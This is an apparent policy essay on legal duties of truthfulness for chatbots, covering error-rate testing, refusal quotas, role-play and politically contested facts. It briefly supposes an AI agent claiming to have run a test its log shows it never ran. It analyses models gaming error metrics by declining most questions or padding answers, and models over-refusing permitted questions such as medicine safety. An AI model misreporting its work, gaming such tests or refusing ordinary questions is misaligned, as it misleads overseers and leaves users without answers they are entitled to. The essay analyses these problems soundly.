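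The shop's chatbot in statement B would be negligent if it had the refund policy and promised something else. If the shop never gave it the policy, the shop is negligent instead. Statement C contains nothing false, so the only duty that clearly applies is a duty to disclose steering, which the FTC's proposal would also require. In statement D, an agent reports a test that its log shows it never ran. That would breach the first two duties in the table, provided somebody compares the report with the log.

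The Energy Department's contract terms already combine versions of all these duties except the first. A customer can impose such duties more easily than a legislature can, because it knows what it will use the model for, can test for that use and can stop paying. A law for general-purpose chatbots would have to cover answers on subjects as different as recipes and criminal records, and in the United States it would also have to comply with the First Amendment.

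A duty to correct seems the easiest to enact first, since it doesn't require a regulator to define truth for every subject in advance. But it would miss most of the small errors that concern Wachter and colleagues, because users rarely notice them. A regulator that tests models can find those errors, so the choice of test is important.

### An error-rate standard in numbers

Suppose a regulator asks each model 1,000 factual questions and allows an error rate of 5%. The regulator has to decide whether to measure that rate against all the questions or only the ones the model answers.

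| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors as a share of questions | Errors as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 920 | 80 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| Declines most questions | 279 | 21 | 700 | 2.1% | 7% |
| Declines when least sure | 830 | 20 | 150 | 2% | 2.4% |

The regulator would do better to count errors per answer than per question, because this rewards a model for identifying which of its answers are doubtful. When it counts errors per question, the model that declines most questions passes easily, although its answers are hardly more reliable than those of the model that answers everything. Counting per answer passes only the model that declines when its confidence is lowest.

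A system could game either method. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 999 would have an error rate of zero. Evans and colleagues also warn against counting errors per claim, because a system can pad its answers with obvious truths. If the model that answers everything makes 1,000 claims, it could cut its error rate from 8% to 4% by adding 1,000 more like "Paris is in France."

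A low error rate isn't always worth the silence it costs. The model that answers everything gives 641 more right answers than the one that declines most questions, and 59 more wrong ones. Its users are better off overall if

641 × benefit of a right answer > 59 × harm of a wrong answer

which is true unless a wrong answer does about 11 times as much harm as a right one does good. For film trivia it almost certainly doesn't, but for drug doses or criminal convictions it easily could. A single error rate for all subjects would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. The regulator could set separate limits for a few dangerous subjects and leave trivia to competition.

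### Over-refusal

A duty that punishes false answers but not silence gives providers a reason to have their models refuse to answer. A woman who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be worse off with no answer than with one from a model that is right 98% of the time, particularly if she then takes both. Models also tend to be least certain about obscure subjects, so people with unusual questions would get the most refusals.

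A regulator could set a minimum as well as a maximum, for example by requiring a model to answer 80% of the test questions that have a known answer. China's technical standard for generative AI services does something similar. It requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their models should answer. In a test on at least 300 of these, drawn at random, a model may refuse no more than 5%. The standard also requires models to refuse at least 95% of another set of questions, so the state decides which subjects a chatbot must discuss and which it must avoid.

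Forbidding refusals altogether would be a mistake. The GSA's March draft barred AI systems from refusing to answer because of a company's own policies. Baker Botts pointed out that this could conflict with the truthfulness requirement in the same clause, because many refusals cover topics on which the provider knows its model is unreliable. The agency dropped the ban in June. A better rule would let a model decline to answer but expect it to give whatever information it can support. A model asked about the medicines could say that it isn't sure about the combination, name the ingredient of concern and suggest asking a pharmacist.

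### Fiction and role-play

A chatbot that writes a detective story makes false statements without deceiving anyone, so a duty of truthfulness that covered every false statement would also cover fiction. The executive order avoids this problem by limiting its duty to prompts that seek factual information or analysis. Evans and colleagues would interpret an ambiguous statement by how listeners were likely to understand it, much as defamation law does with satire. Under either approach, a chatbot could still write lies for a fictional villain or a one-sided speech at a user's request.

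Role-play is harder because users can move in and out of it. Suppose a chatbot is playing the ship's doctor in a space adventure, and the user asks how many painkillers he can safely take. If he has a real headache, an answer made up for the story could poison him. The chatbot often can't tell whether the question is real, so the duty should apply in any role when a wrong answer could injure someone. The chatbot could give the correct dose in the doctor's voice without spoiling the game.

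Real people need similar protection. If a user asks a chatbot for a story in which a named local accountant steals from his clients, the provider has a good defence even if the user later posts the story as news. But it does not have a good defence if the chatbot tells somebody else as fact that the accountant is a thief.

### Contested facts

Evans and colleagues use the minimum wage as an example of a question on which informed people disagree. They would let an evaluator penalise a system for stating flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but not for expressing the same view with its uncertainty. A system could also report what surveys of economists have found, which anyone can check. The risk is that systems will fill every answer with caveats. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that use fewer. That preference seems likely to limit caveats if evaluators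 penalise only serious errors, but a provider that fears a fine for every small mistake will probably keep adding them even if they annoy some customers.

When facts are contested, who decides what is true matters more than how the duty is worded. China's measures require accuracy in the same article that requires upholding "core socialist values", and the agency responsible for both requirements also censors the internet. A chatbot that gave an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre almost certainly would not satisfy that agency.

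American buyers have far less power, but the executive order also brings politics into its account of truth. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with distorted output, although researchers study and dispute both. Under the GSA's June draft, the government could test a model at any time, with questions it had to disclose only if it used the results to penalise the contractor. Secrecy prevents providers from tuning their models to the questions, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the questions test facts or loyalty. The agency could publish each set of questions, with the answers it counted as true, once it had finished using them.
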